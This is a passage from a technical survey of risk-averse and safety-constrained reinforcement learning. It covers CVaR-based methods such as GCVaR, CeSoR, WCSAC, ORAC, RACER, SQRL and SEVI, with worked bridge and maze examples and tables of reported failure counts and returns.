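Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum often raised the small actors' returns considerably, and on a hopping task it sometimes took them above those of a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. Using the mean also helped a full-sized actor that received only a third of its usual inputs. Several ways of regularising the critics also raised their estimates but improved returns little, so higher estimates alone were not enough to raise returns.

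These experiments support a link between pessimism and poor data, but they do not isolate the effect of exploration, because replacing the minimum with the mean or maximum also changed how the critics and actor were trained. The evidence for underestimation is also incomplete, because Mastikhina and colleagues infer it from critic values lower than the full-sized agent's, and a worse policy also has lower true values.

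### Blindness to success in the Guarded Maze

Caution about known randomness can also stop an agent from learning a safe route, even when the agent has already tried it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in the Guarded Maze, which resembles the bridge example but has more steps. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. A short path leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and deducts a random amount, 32 points on average. A long path avoids the guard.

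The guard's penalty averages 6.4 points per trip, less than the penalty for the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return. However, in the worst 5 per cent of trips along the short path, the guard's penalty alone is about 76 points. An agent that takes the long path and reaches the target never gets a return below −16, and one that wanders without reaching either the guard or the target gets −32. The long path is therefore best by CVaR at 0.05, followed by wandering and then the short path.

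Greenberg and colleagues trained agents with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly from the returns of complete episodes. The standard risk-averse version, GCVaR, runs a batch of N episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. Each of these episodes changes the policy in proportion to

R − q

where R is its return and q is the batch's α-quantile. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, the agent learns from 20 of them.

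The valley example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a return of 0. At first it picks the road, the bridge and home equally often. In a batch of 400 episodes, the worst 20 are about seven collapses and 13 episodes at home, so q is 0. Each collapse contributes −10 and pushes the policy away from the bridge. Once the agent stops crossing the bridge, it takes the road in about half the episodes and stays at home in the rest. The worst 20 episodes now all have a return of 0, so R − q is zero for each and learning stops. The algorithm uses none of the roughly 200 episodes in which the agent took the road and got a return of 1.

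GCVaR failed in the same way in the maze. Early in training, about 70 per cent of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10 per cent by the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the long path's share rose to as much as 50 per cent, but no long-path episode appeared among the worst 5 per cent. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all had a return of −32, so the agent had nothing to learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

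They also prove that it is hard to escape. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than α. The probability that a better return enters the training signal within n updates is then at most

n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance that the worst 5 per cent of a batch will contain a success is about one in 80 million, even over a million updates. Larger batches do not help, because they make this even less likely. Starting from a policy trained to maximise the mean did not help in the maze either, since that policy already tended to take the short path.

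### Relaxing the risk level while making conditions harder

CeSoR, the method Greenberg and colleagues propose, makes two changes to training. The first is to start with α at 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and to lower it gradually. At update m out of M, the risk level is

α′ = max{ α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(0.8M) }

In the maze, where training lasts 250 updates, the agent learns from roughly the worst half of episodes at update 100 and only the worst 5 per cent from update 200 onwards.

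On its own, this change led the agent to the short path, because an agent that learns from all episodes maximises the mean. By the time the risk level was low enough to penalise the risk of meeting the guard, the agent had stopped trying the long path.

The second change is to oversample difficult conditions. A sampler controls the guard's probability and average charge, and after each batch it moves them towards the values seen in the worst episodes. It uses the original conditions for 20 per cent of episodes to detect changes in the source of danger. A weight on each episode corrects for the oversampling. For example, if the sampler raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and one without gets 0.8/0.2 = 4.

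The sampler makes better use of the data. Sampling exactly from the worst 5 per cent would cut the variance of the policy updates by a factor of at least 20, although the sampler can only approximate this. Greenberg and colleagues also credit the sampler with keeping the agent risk-averse while α′ is still high. Exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average, so this effect must have another cause. One possible cause is that they limit the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which can leave the largest charges with too much weight.

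The sampler alone failed in the maze, as GCVaR had. Only the combination learned the long path. After that, the guard no longer affected returns, and the sampler gradually returned to the original conditions.

CeSoR also did well on two other simulated tasks with α = 0.01. In one, a car follows an erratic driver who makes an emergency stop in about 4 per cent of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the baselines', while GCVaR had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. In the other, the agent rents servers for a service that has a surge of requests once in 72 episodes on average. GCVaR always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when needed. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17 per cent lower than GCVaR's, and its average cost was 33 per cent lower.

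The method requires control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides but a real road usually does not. Oversampling dangerous conditions also causes more failures during training. The published version works only with policy gradients, although Greenberg and colleagues report that distributional critics trained for CVaR have similar limitations.

### An agent that takes neither path

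Some designers count safety costs separately from the reward and set a cost budget for the worst episodes. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), for example, maximises the reward minus λ times the amount by which the CVaR of the cost exceeds the budget, and adjusts the weight λ during training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that WCSAC can get stuck in the Guarded Maze and take neither path.

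In this version of the maze, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. The budget is 5 at α = 0.05. If the guard is present in 10 per cent of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average but 20 in the worst 5 per cent, so only the long path reaches the target within the budget. The paper attributes WCSAC's failure to critics that overestimate the long path's cost, which discourages the agent from trying it.

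The proposed remedy, ORAC, adds an exploration policy like OAC's to WCSAC. This policy uses an upper bound on the reward and a lower bound on the tail cost. The reward bound is again the critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. For the cost bound, an ensemble of distributional critics estimates each quantile, and ORAC subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their mean estimate of it. ORAC then computes CVaR from the lowered quantiles.

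Suppose two critics estimate the long path's cost at 4 and 8. Their mean of 6 is over the budget, but subtracting two standard deviations, as ORAC does in the maze, lowers the estimate to 2. If both critics have learned that the short path can cost 20, their estimates of its tail agree, so nothing is subtracted and the estimate stays at 20. The agent is therefore optimistic about uncertain costs while remaining cautious about risks it has already learned.

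ORAC then shifts its actions to increase

reward bound − λ̄ × cost bound, with λ̄ = max{0, λ − (budget − cost bound)}

With λ = 3, the weight λ̄ is 18 for the short path and 0 for the long path, so only the reward guides exploration on the long path. ORAC reduces the shift to zero during training.

With a guard probability of 0.15, ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a probability of 0.1, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. Ten runs are too few for either comparison to be conclusive, but both favour ORAC. The paper also reports that ORAC learned faster in the first setting, averaging 230,000 steps against WCSAC's 308,000, but it counts each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC's average is about 180,000, so ORAC was more reliable there but not faster. Besides ORAC's optimism, a bonus of 1 in the upper right corner encouraged exploration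 of the long path. The researchers added it because agents in early experiments got stuck in that corner.

The remaining tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, and CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent heats and cools a building and has to prepare its battery for power cuts:

| Task and α | Cost budget | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR cost, WCSAC | CVaR cost, ORAC |
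|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 0.25 | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 0.05 | 720 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

ORAC earned more reward in four of the five rows, but the spreads across runs overlap in every row. Its performance also depends on its settings. On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, the researchers tried two other degrees of optimism about cost and two about reward, and all four went over the budget. They say ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

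### Optimism about a CVaR policy

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Dann and colleagues (2020) had already combined optimism with CVaR for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Once the agent has tried an action n times, their method subtracts c/√n from the cumulative probability of every return below the highest possible one, stopping at zero. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the best. The agent then takes the action whose adjusted distribution has the highest CVaR.

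Suppose c = 0.5, α = 0.1 and the highest possible return is 2. After 25 crossings, the method can remove up to 0.1 of probability, so it ignores a collapse with an estimated probability of 0.05, and the bridge appears to return 2 every time. After 400 crossings, it removes only 0.025, and the bridge's CVaR is −1. If the estimated probability stays close to 0.05, the agent switches to the road after about 144 crossings and seven collapses. An agent without optimism would usually stop using the bridge after the first collapse.

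The extra crossings only do harm on this bridge, but they help when an early accident makes a bridge look more dangerous than it is. If the bridge collapsed once in 1,000 crossings, its CVaR at 0.1 would be 1.88 and a cautious agent should use it. An agent without optimism would then abandon the bridge for good if it collapsed in the first 119 crossings, which has a probability of about 11 per cent. The optimistic agent would abandon it after a single collapse only if that collapse happened in the first three crossings.

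Keramati and colleagues report that their method found good CVaR policies faster than earlier methods in several simulations. The method measures uncertainty by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state, while ORAC uses the disagreement between critics. Counting works well when the states fit in a small table. In a large problem, an agent may never see the same state twice, so the method must replace counts with a measure that treats similar states alike.

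### Why the spread of returns is a poor exploration bonus

The spread that a distributional critic outputs for each action mostly measures the randomness of the environment, which remains after the agent has nothing left to learn. This makes the spread a poor substitute for an ensemble in guiding exploration, even though using it would avoid the extra training.

In Thompson sampling, a common exploration method, the agent keeps a probability distribution (a posterior) over each action's unknown mean reward. It draws one value from each posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. With more data, the posteriors narrow and the agent settles on the best action.

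Now suppose the agent draws from the distribution of returns instead. The bridge's draw is 2 with probability 0.95, which beats the road's 1, so the agent crosses in 95 per cent of episodes however much data it has. If a collapse gave −10,000, the bridge's mean would be about −498, and the agent would lose about 474 per episode compared with always taking the road. A worse collapse would increase this loss without limit but leave the agent's choices unchanged. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally in a lemma that sampling from a return distribution as if it were a posterior can be arbitrarily bad.

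The spread can also be too small for the actions the agent has tried least. If a distributional critic happens to output 0.5 at every quantile level for the untried ferry, every draw is 0.5 and the agent never boards it.

Mavrin and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, address the first problem by multiplying the spread by a factor that shrinks over time, proportional to √(log t / t), where t is the number of steps. Leaving out the constant, this factor is about 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 10,000, so permanent randomness eventually stops attracting the agent. They also measure only the spread above the median. The bridge gets no bonus because its returns above the median are all 2, but its mirror image, which has a rare return of 12.8, does get one. However, the factor depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent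 has tried each action, so the bonus may be almost gone before the agent first tries the ferry.

Other methods, such as Clements and colleagues' agent, estimate the two uncertainties separately, so the bridge no longer gets an exploration bonus for its known randomness, and the ferry gets one for as long as the critics disagree about it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes OVD-Explorer (2024) as a method that explores optimistically while avoiding high aleatoric uncertainty, but that aims for a higher average reward, whereas ORAC has to stay within a cost budget.

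## Failures while the agent is still learning

Optimistic exploration makes an agent try more actions, and on a real machine some of those trials cause damage. A cautious objective does not prevent this at first, because the agent may not have seen a failure yet. The probability of crossing the bridge ten times without a collapse is 0.60. After ten such crossings, a penalty for collapses, a risk measure and an ensemble of critics all leave the bridge's estimated value at 2.

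A cleverer algorithm would not help, because until the first collapse an agent on the dangerous bridge sees what it would see on a sound one and so acts the same way. If it would cross a sound bridge 100 times during training, it will cross the dangerous one until the bridge collapses or the agent has made 100 crossings. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse on each crossing, the probability of a collapse during training is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

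Caution before the first collapse must therefore come from something other than the crossings, such as prior knowledge. If the designer adds one imaginary collapse to the record, the estimated collapse probability after n safe crossings is 1/(n + 1). An agent that maximises the mean then prefers the bridge once n reaches 12, and one that maximises CVaR at 0.1 prefers it once n reaches 120. But before the first crossing the bridge's estimated value is −10, so either agent stays on the road and never changes its estimate unless it is given someone else's records of crossings.

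A designer can avoid this deadlock by having the agent start with a milder version of the dangerous action, if one exists. For example, the agent could cross on foot before crossing with a loaded truck. Disagreement between critics can also help, but only for actions the agent has not tried, because there are no data on those actions to make the critics agree.

### Mixing the critics before taking CVaR

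*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines restricted actions with disagreement between critics. The method is meant for a small car learning to drive fast off-road on the vehicle itself, where a crash can damage the car and a person has to reset it. The agent trains several distributional critics with fixed bins, as in C51. It averages the probabilities that the critics give to each return and trains the actor to maximise the CVaR of the resulting mixture distribution.

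Suppose one critic predicts a return of 2 with certainty, while another assigns probability 0.2 to −10 and 0.8 to 2. At level 0.1, their CVaRs are 2 and −10, which average to −4. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, −10 has probability 0.1 and fills the worst tenth, so the mixture's CVaR is −10. Averaging the critics' quantiles level by level also gives −4, because CVaR is an average of quantiles.

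The CVaR of a mixture of the critics' return distributions never exceeds the average of their separate CVaRs. CVaR can be written as the maximum of an objective over a threshold s, and for any fixed s, the mixture's objective is the average of the critics' objectives. Each critic's own CVaR uses the best s for that critic, whereas the mixture must use a single s for all of them. The paper's proof instead treats the mixture as a weighted sum of the returns, which is a different random variable, but the theorem is correct.

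Stachowicz and Levine also prove that the gap is at most the average Wasserstein distance between each critic's tail and the mixture's tail. In the example these distances are 12 and 0, so the bound is 6, which equals the gap between −4 and −10. The gap can be zero even when critics disagree. If one critic assigns probability 0.1 to a return of −10 and another assigns probability 0.1 to a return of −6, the mixture's CVaR at 0.1 is −8, which is the average of the two critics' CVaRs. Mixing adds caution when critics disagree about how likely a failure is, but not when they disagree only about how bad it would be.

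In a large ensemble, a risk that only one critic predicts can also have less effect on the mixture's CVaR. Suppose nine critics predict 2 for certain and one predicts −10 with probability 0.2 and 2 otherwise. The mixture then gives −10 a probability of 0.02, and its CVaR at 0.1 is −0.4. This is still below the road's 1, but far above the lone critic's own CVaR of −10. A similar case occurred in a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, where only one critic predicted the risk of failure. The mixture's mean remained high, but its CVaR dropped sharply.

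In addition to random disagreement between critics, RACER uses an extra training term that spreads out the critics' predicted return distribution for actions beyond the current limits and narrows it for actions the agent has taken. If the bins run from −10 to 10, a uniform distribution has a mean of 0 but a CVaR at 0.1 of about −9.2. Conservative Q-learning lowers the mean value of unfamiliar actions, whereas RACER widens their predicted return distributions, which lowers their CVaR. The size of this penalty therefore depends on the lowest return the designer includes in the bins.

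### Limits that widen with confidence

The car begins with a low speed limit, which rises during training. To keep the actor's output a between the limits v⁻ and v⁺, RACER passes it through

μ + η tanh((a − μ)/η)

where μ is the midpoint of the limits and η is half the distance between them. With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, an output of 1.2 becomes 1.20 and an output of 5 becomes 2.00. If the upper limit rises to 4, the same outputs become 1.24 and 3.81. The slow action hardly changes, so the agent keeps what it has learned at low speed.

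RACER adjusts the upper limit to increase the same CVaR that it uses to train the actor. If the critics predict that the worst tenth of returns would improve at slightly higher speeds, the limit rises. If their predictions for those speeds disagree, or include rollovers, it stops rising. This works only if the designer knows which actions are cautious and if failures at the limits give some warning of worse ones beyond them.

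Stachowicz and Levine tested the method on a simulated off-road car, with five runs of 250,000 steps on each terrain. They counted every rollover during training as a failure. One baseline was WCSAC, which limits a tail cost estimated with a Gaussian critic.

| Agent | Failures, flat | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Failures, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
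| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic component | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without action limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had about a quarter as many failures as SAC and still learned to drive faster. Both reduced versions had fewer than half as many failures as SAC. Each kept CVaR and one of the other two components, so the table does not show how much CVaR would achieve alone. The action limits prevented failures mainly early in training, and final speeds were slightly higher without them.

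The risk-sensitive agents failed less often than the risk-neutral agents and ended up driving faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that this is because rare crashes produce large squared errors that disturb an ordinary critic. However, speed fell sharply when the agent was so cautious that it considered only the worst 5 per cent of returns or less.

Failure counts are hard to interpret without a measure of performance, because an agent can avoid failing by barely moving. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, WCSAC fell over only 14 times, close to RACER's 11, but its final speed was 0.03, compared with RACER's 9.61.

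The real car, a tenth of full size, failed four times while learning a figure-of-eight course with SAC and twice with RACER. Two of SAC's failures and none of RACER's happened above 2 metres per second. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 metres per second against SAC's 2.92. Six failures are too few to establish a difference in failure rate. If both agents were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time.

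### Avoiding the unknown or trying it

RACER avoids actions on which its critics disagree, but the agent of Clements and colleagues sometimes takes an action because its value is uncertain. This agent adds two auxiliary networks to a quantile version of the deep Q-network. If their outputs at quantile level i are Aᵢ and Bᵢ, it estimates the two uncertainties as

epistemic variance = half the average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

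aleatoric variance = the covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ across levels

Suppose network A predicts a return of 0 or 4 with equal probability for an untried action, while network B predicts 2 for certain. The covariance between their outputs is 0 because B's do not vary, so the agent applies no risk penalty, although A's spread alone would suggest an aleatoric variance of 4. The epistemic variance is 2, so the agent draws a random value around its estimate of the mean. If that estimate is 2, the draw will often exceed the road's return of 1, and the agent will try the action. RACER would mix the two predictions, get a CVaR of 0 at level 0.1, and take the road.

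Trying the action is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine it can cause accidents. The penalty for aleatoric uncertainty cannot prevent the first ones, because the networks need data on bad outcomes before they can estimate how variable the returns are. In the cliff experiment, this penalty reduced the total number of falls, but the agent still had to go onto the ledge to learn about the wind.

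Exploration may also continue for a long time. Clements and colleagues trained a risk-neutral agent on a set of simplified Atari games and found that, at the end of training, roughly 10 to 20 per cent of its actions were still not the ones with the highest estimated mean.

### Critics that estimate the probability of failure

A designer can also leave the reward critic alone and train a separate critic to predict failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call their version SQRL. Its safety critic F learns from the equation

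F(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[F(s′, a′)]

where c(s) is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the agent samples several actions, discards those with F above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest F.

Without discounting, the bridge has F = 0.05. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 is allowed to cross it, but one with a threshold of 0.02 is not. F does not depend on the size of the loss, so the designer has to choose a lower threshold for more serious failures.

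Discounting weakens the filter even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the agent has a 0.005 probability of failing at each step and γ is 0.9. Then F is about 0.043, so every action passes a threshold of 0.05, yet the agent has a 39 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem but requires the critic to predict further ahead.

The safety critic also has to learn to recognize failure. SQRL pre-trains it where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. During this phase, the agent samples actions just below the threshold to locate the boundary. It then learns a harder task with the filter in place.

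In one test by Srinivasan and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell in about 5 per cent of cases with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate with SQRL was 1 per cent. The agent went around the pits with a threshold of 0.05 and between them with a threshold of 0.2. When a simulated hand learned to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube least often with SQRL but performed the task better with SAC.

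These rates exclude failures during pre-training. The safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right, that its training data cover everything the agent meets later, and that a safe action is always available. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes rare hazards.

Stachowicz and Levine tested a safety critic without prior failure data in their driving simulator. The agent had 245 failures on flat ground and 265 on bumpy ground, fewer than SAC but far more than RACER. They acknowledge that the lack of earlier data may have made the critic less accurate. The result supports the case for pre-training, but it is not a fair test of SQRL as originally designed.

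### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support using uncertainty to prevent failures during training. The most direct evidence comes from *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), which trained a robot arm to insert a USB connector. Its safety critic predicts both the risk of failure and its own uncertainty. When either is too high, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position.

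The critic estimates its uncertainty without an ensemble. Its output ν represents how much evidence supports the prediction, and the epistemic variance is b/(ν(k − 1)), where b and k are also outputs. With b = 1 and k = 2, the variance is 1 when ν is 1 and 0.1 when ν is 10. The threshold for the USB task was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over in the first case. In the second, it would take over only if the predicted risk was high. The network learns ν from its prediction errors rather than by counting observations, so the estimate can be wrong.

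Each method trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 49 | 61% |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, so the drop from 32 to 15 is good evidence for the uncertainty test, even with only three sessions. The benefit was smaller in simulation. SEVI had 154 unsafe events when removing a block from a stack, compared with 220 for the SQRL-style critic, and 310 compared with 358 when placing a nut on a peg. Across the three tasks, the combined test led to 31 per cent fewer unsafe events than a test of uncertainty alone.

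SEVI also depends on earlier failures. Shithil and Liu trained its critic on recorded failures and set the critic's thresholds with 50 failed and 50 successful attempts. For the USB task, they also collected 200 demonstrations of recovery by remote control. SEVI had 34 fewer unsafe events per session than SAC, so a designer who had to produce the 50 failed attempts on the real arm would need more than one session to offset them. The critic missed 43 per cent of failing attempts when the researchers added distracting objects or changed the cable layout.

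Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, treat uncertainty more strictly. Their agent, Dyna-SAuR, learns an ensemble of models that predict the next state, and trains a safety filter in episodes simulated with those models. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and predictable. If the agent fails or the models' predictions disagree too much, the episode ends with a large penalty. As the agent collects real data, the predictions agree over a larger region and the filter allows more actions.

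Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. When balancing a pole while moving a cart to a goal, it failed at most once per run. A similar model-based agent without a filter earned higher returns on both tasks. On a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR's returns stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that the predictable region expands too slowly when the state has many dimensions. The method also needs initial data, and the failure counts for all methods start after that data is collected.

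Prior knowledge can reduce failures just as sharply without an estimate of uncertainty. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gives a walking robot a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region, such as a range of postures close to standing upright. The region grows during training. The agent updates its policy only from the actions it chose itself, but counts rewards from the whole episode. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this update is unbiased for the agent and recovery controller together.

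In simulation, PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer on three robots. These ratios depend heavily on the baseline. In RACER's driving test on flat ground, PPO had 2,750 failures and SAC had 287. SafeExplorer also starts with a working recovery controller, which may take a lot of work to build. On the simulated Ant, 8.7 per cent of that controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

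Other recent methods combine several of these ideas. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a safety policy with an ensemble of distributional critics and a second ensemble that predicts the worst moment of an episode instead of a discounted total. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and colleagues, 2026) uses truncated quantile critics to guide exploration while limiting its cost, and reports that cost stayed under control during data collection.

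An algorithm that learns faster can still have larger safety violations during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far an agent's cost exceeds its limit, averaged over all of training. One algorithm, P3O, learned faster than two other methods on five of eight tasks, but had the largest violations on seven. On a simulated humanoid, its average excess was larger than the limit.

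In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), agents that started with a basic driving controller made faster early progress and crashed far less during training than agents that learned from scratch. With one of the two basic controllers, the agent crashed fewer than 500 times in total. It crashed more with the other, and the paper's likely explanation is that this controller already drove faster while the agent explored.

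## Limits on the cost of the worst episodes

Many safety rules limit the total harm in an episode instead of forbidding every failure. A delivery robot, for example, might have permission to spend at most 25 of its 1,000 steps too close to pedestrians. For such tasks, designers usually keep the reward for doing the job separate from a cost for unsafe steps, and set a budget for the total cost. In the resulting constrained decision problem, the agent looks for the policy that solves

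maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where C is the sum of the costs in an episode and d is the cost budget.

Suppose a collapse of the bridge has a cost of 1, in addition to its effect on the return, and the budget for the mean cost is 0.02. Always crossing has a mean cost of 0.05, which exceeds the budget. The best policy within the budget crosses in 40 per cent of episodes, chosen at random, and has a mean cost of 0.02 and a mean return of 1.16.

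Most algorithms look for such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training. The agent maximises E[R] − λE[C], and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates

λ ← max{0, λ + η (average cost − d)}

The weight therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. In the bridge example, the agent is indifferent between crossing and taking the road at λ = 8, which a fixed penalty for collapses had to exceed to keep it on the road. When λ is lower, the agent crosses and λ rises by 0.03η on average. When λ is higher, the agent takes the road and λ falls by 0.02η. As a result, λ stays around 8 and the agent crosses about 40 per cent of the time. The designer has to choose only the budget, because the algorithm finds the penalty. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are versions of SAC and PPO with such a multiplier.

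### Policies that are within budget on average

A limit on the mean cost can still allow episodes with very high costs, as a simple example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 100. The multiplier depends only on the mean, so it falls by the same amount as it would if every episode had a cost of 10, and the agent becomes less cautious.

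Because costs are never negative, CVaR at level α is at most the mean divided by α. A mean limit of 25 therefore allows a CVaR at level 0.1 of up to 250. A mean limit of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25, so a designer can control the tail by using an ordinary algorithm with a lower mean limit. This can be much stricter than necessary, since it also rules out a policy that always costs 10, whose CVaR is only 10.

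*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two steps. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for neither. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, yet it exceeds the limit in 81 per cent of episodes. If the limit applied to CVaR at 0.1 instead of the mean, the agent could move twice in at most 9.5 per cent of episodes. The highest possible mean reward would drop from 1.95 to 1.095, a large loss to avoid exceeding the limit by 0.05. That loss is easier to justify if 1.95 is a real safety threshold than if it is a rough target.

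### How WCSAC limits the tail

WCSAC replaces the mean cost in SAC-Lagrangian with CVaR. Its cost critic learns the distribution of the discounted cost from each state and action onwards. In the original version, one network learns the mean μ of this distribution and another learns its variance v, with the same Bellman equation for the variance that Tang and colleagues used for returns. If the distribution is a bell curve, its CVaR is

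Γ = μ + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) √v

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. At α = 0.1, the factor in front of √v is about 1.75.

Training shifts the actor towards actions with a high value of Q − λΓ plus SAC's usual bonus for random behaviour, where Q is the estimated return. Suppose one action has a mean cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 12. The second has the lower mean cost, but its Γ is 29.1, compared with 13.5 for the first, so the λΓ term favours the first. The algorithm also raises λ when Γ, averaged over stored states, is above the budget, and lowers it otherwise. At α = 1, Γ equals μ and WCSAC becomes SAC-Lagrangian.

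As with returns on the bridge, assuming a normal distribution can understate the cost of the worst episodes. If 10 per cent of episodes cost 35 and the rest cost nothing, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR at 0.1 of about 22, within a budget of 25, while the true value is 35. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) therefore added a version with an implicit quantile network, which estimates the upper quantiles directly, in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. They report that it controlled risk better than the Gaussian version when costs were far from normally distributed.

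### Trust regions and barriers

The multiplier λ can overshoot. If an untrained agent has an average cost of 225 and the budget is 25, each update raises λ by 200η. If λ grows so large that the agent stands still, the cost drops to zero, but each update then lowers λ by only 25η, so λ takes eight times as long to fall as it took to rise.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, avoid the multiplier. At each update, their algorithm, off-policy TRC, looks for the policy with the highest estimated return within a trust region, the set of policies with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy. The estimated CVaR of the new policy's cost must also be within the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets that limit, the algorithm ignores the return and only reduces CVaR.

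The algorithm estimates a new policy's cost from stored data collected by older policies. It weights each stored action by how much more often the new policy would take it than the old one did, so an action that becomes twice as likely counts double. Kim and Oh prove that the error in the resulting CVaR is small when the old, current and new policies are close together. Their proof assumes that the total cost is normally distributed, so TRC shares the weakness of WCSAC's Gaussian critic.

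Kim and Oh tested TRC on five simulated robots, with five runs each, and on a wheeled robot called Jackal. The most informative comparison is between TRC at α = 0.125, which limits CVaR, and TRC at α = 1, which limits the mean. The CVaR version had fewer unsafe steps during training on three of the five simulated robots and about as many on the other two. The two versions scored similarly except on HalfCheetah, where the mean version scored higher. In the Jackal simulation, WCSAC and CPPO, another method with a CVaR limit, produced agents that stood still. Kim and Oh attribute this to the multiplier, although CPPO also estimates CVaR from sampled episodes, which makes its estimates noisy. On the real robot, TRC had no failures in ten episodes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter.

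Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, designed CPPO to constrain the return instead of a separate cost. It requires the CVaR of the return to stay above a threshold, which is meant to make the agent robust to disturbances in what it observes and in how the environment responds. Kim et al. (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, extended the trust-region approach to tasks with several limits, such as collisions and energy use. They report 1.78 times fewer violations than earlier methods on tasks with a single limit.

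A barrier is another alternative to a multiplier. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, add the term

ln(d − ρ)/η

to the objective, where ρ is the CVaR of the cost or another risk measure, and η is a constant that sets the barrier's strength. The term falls without limit as ρ approaches the budget, which pushes the policy back. However, the logarithm is undefined once ρ exceeds the budget, so the barrier works only for a policy that is already safe.

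### A critic's estimate and the cost of an episode

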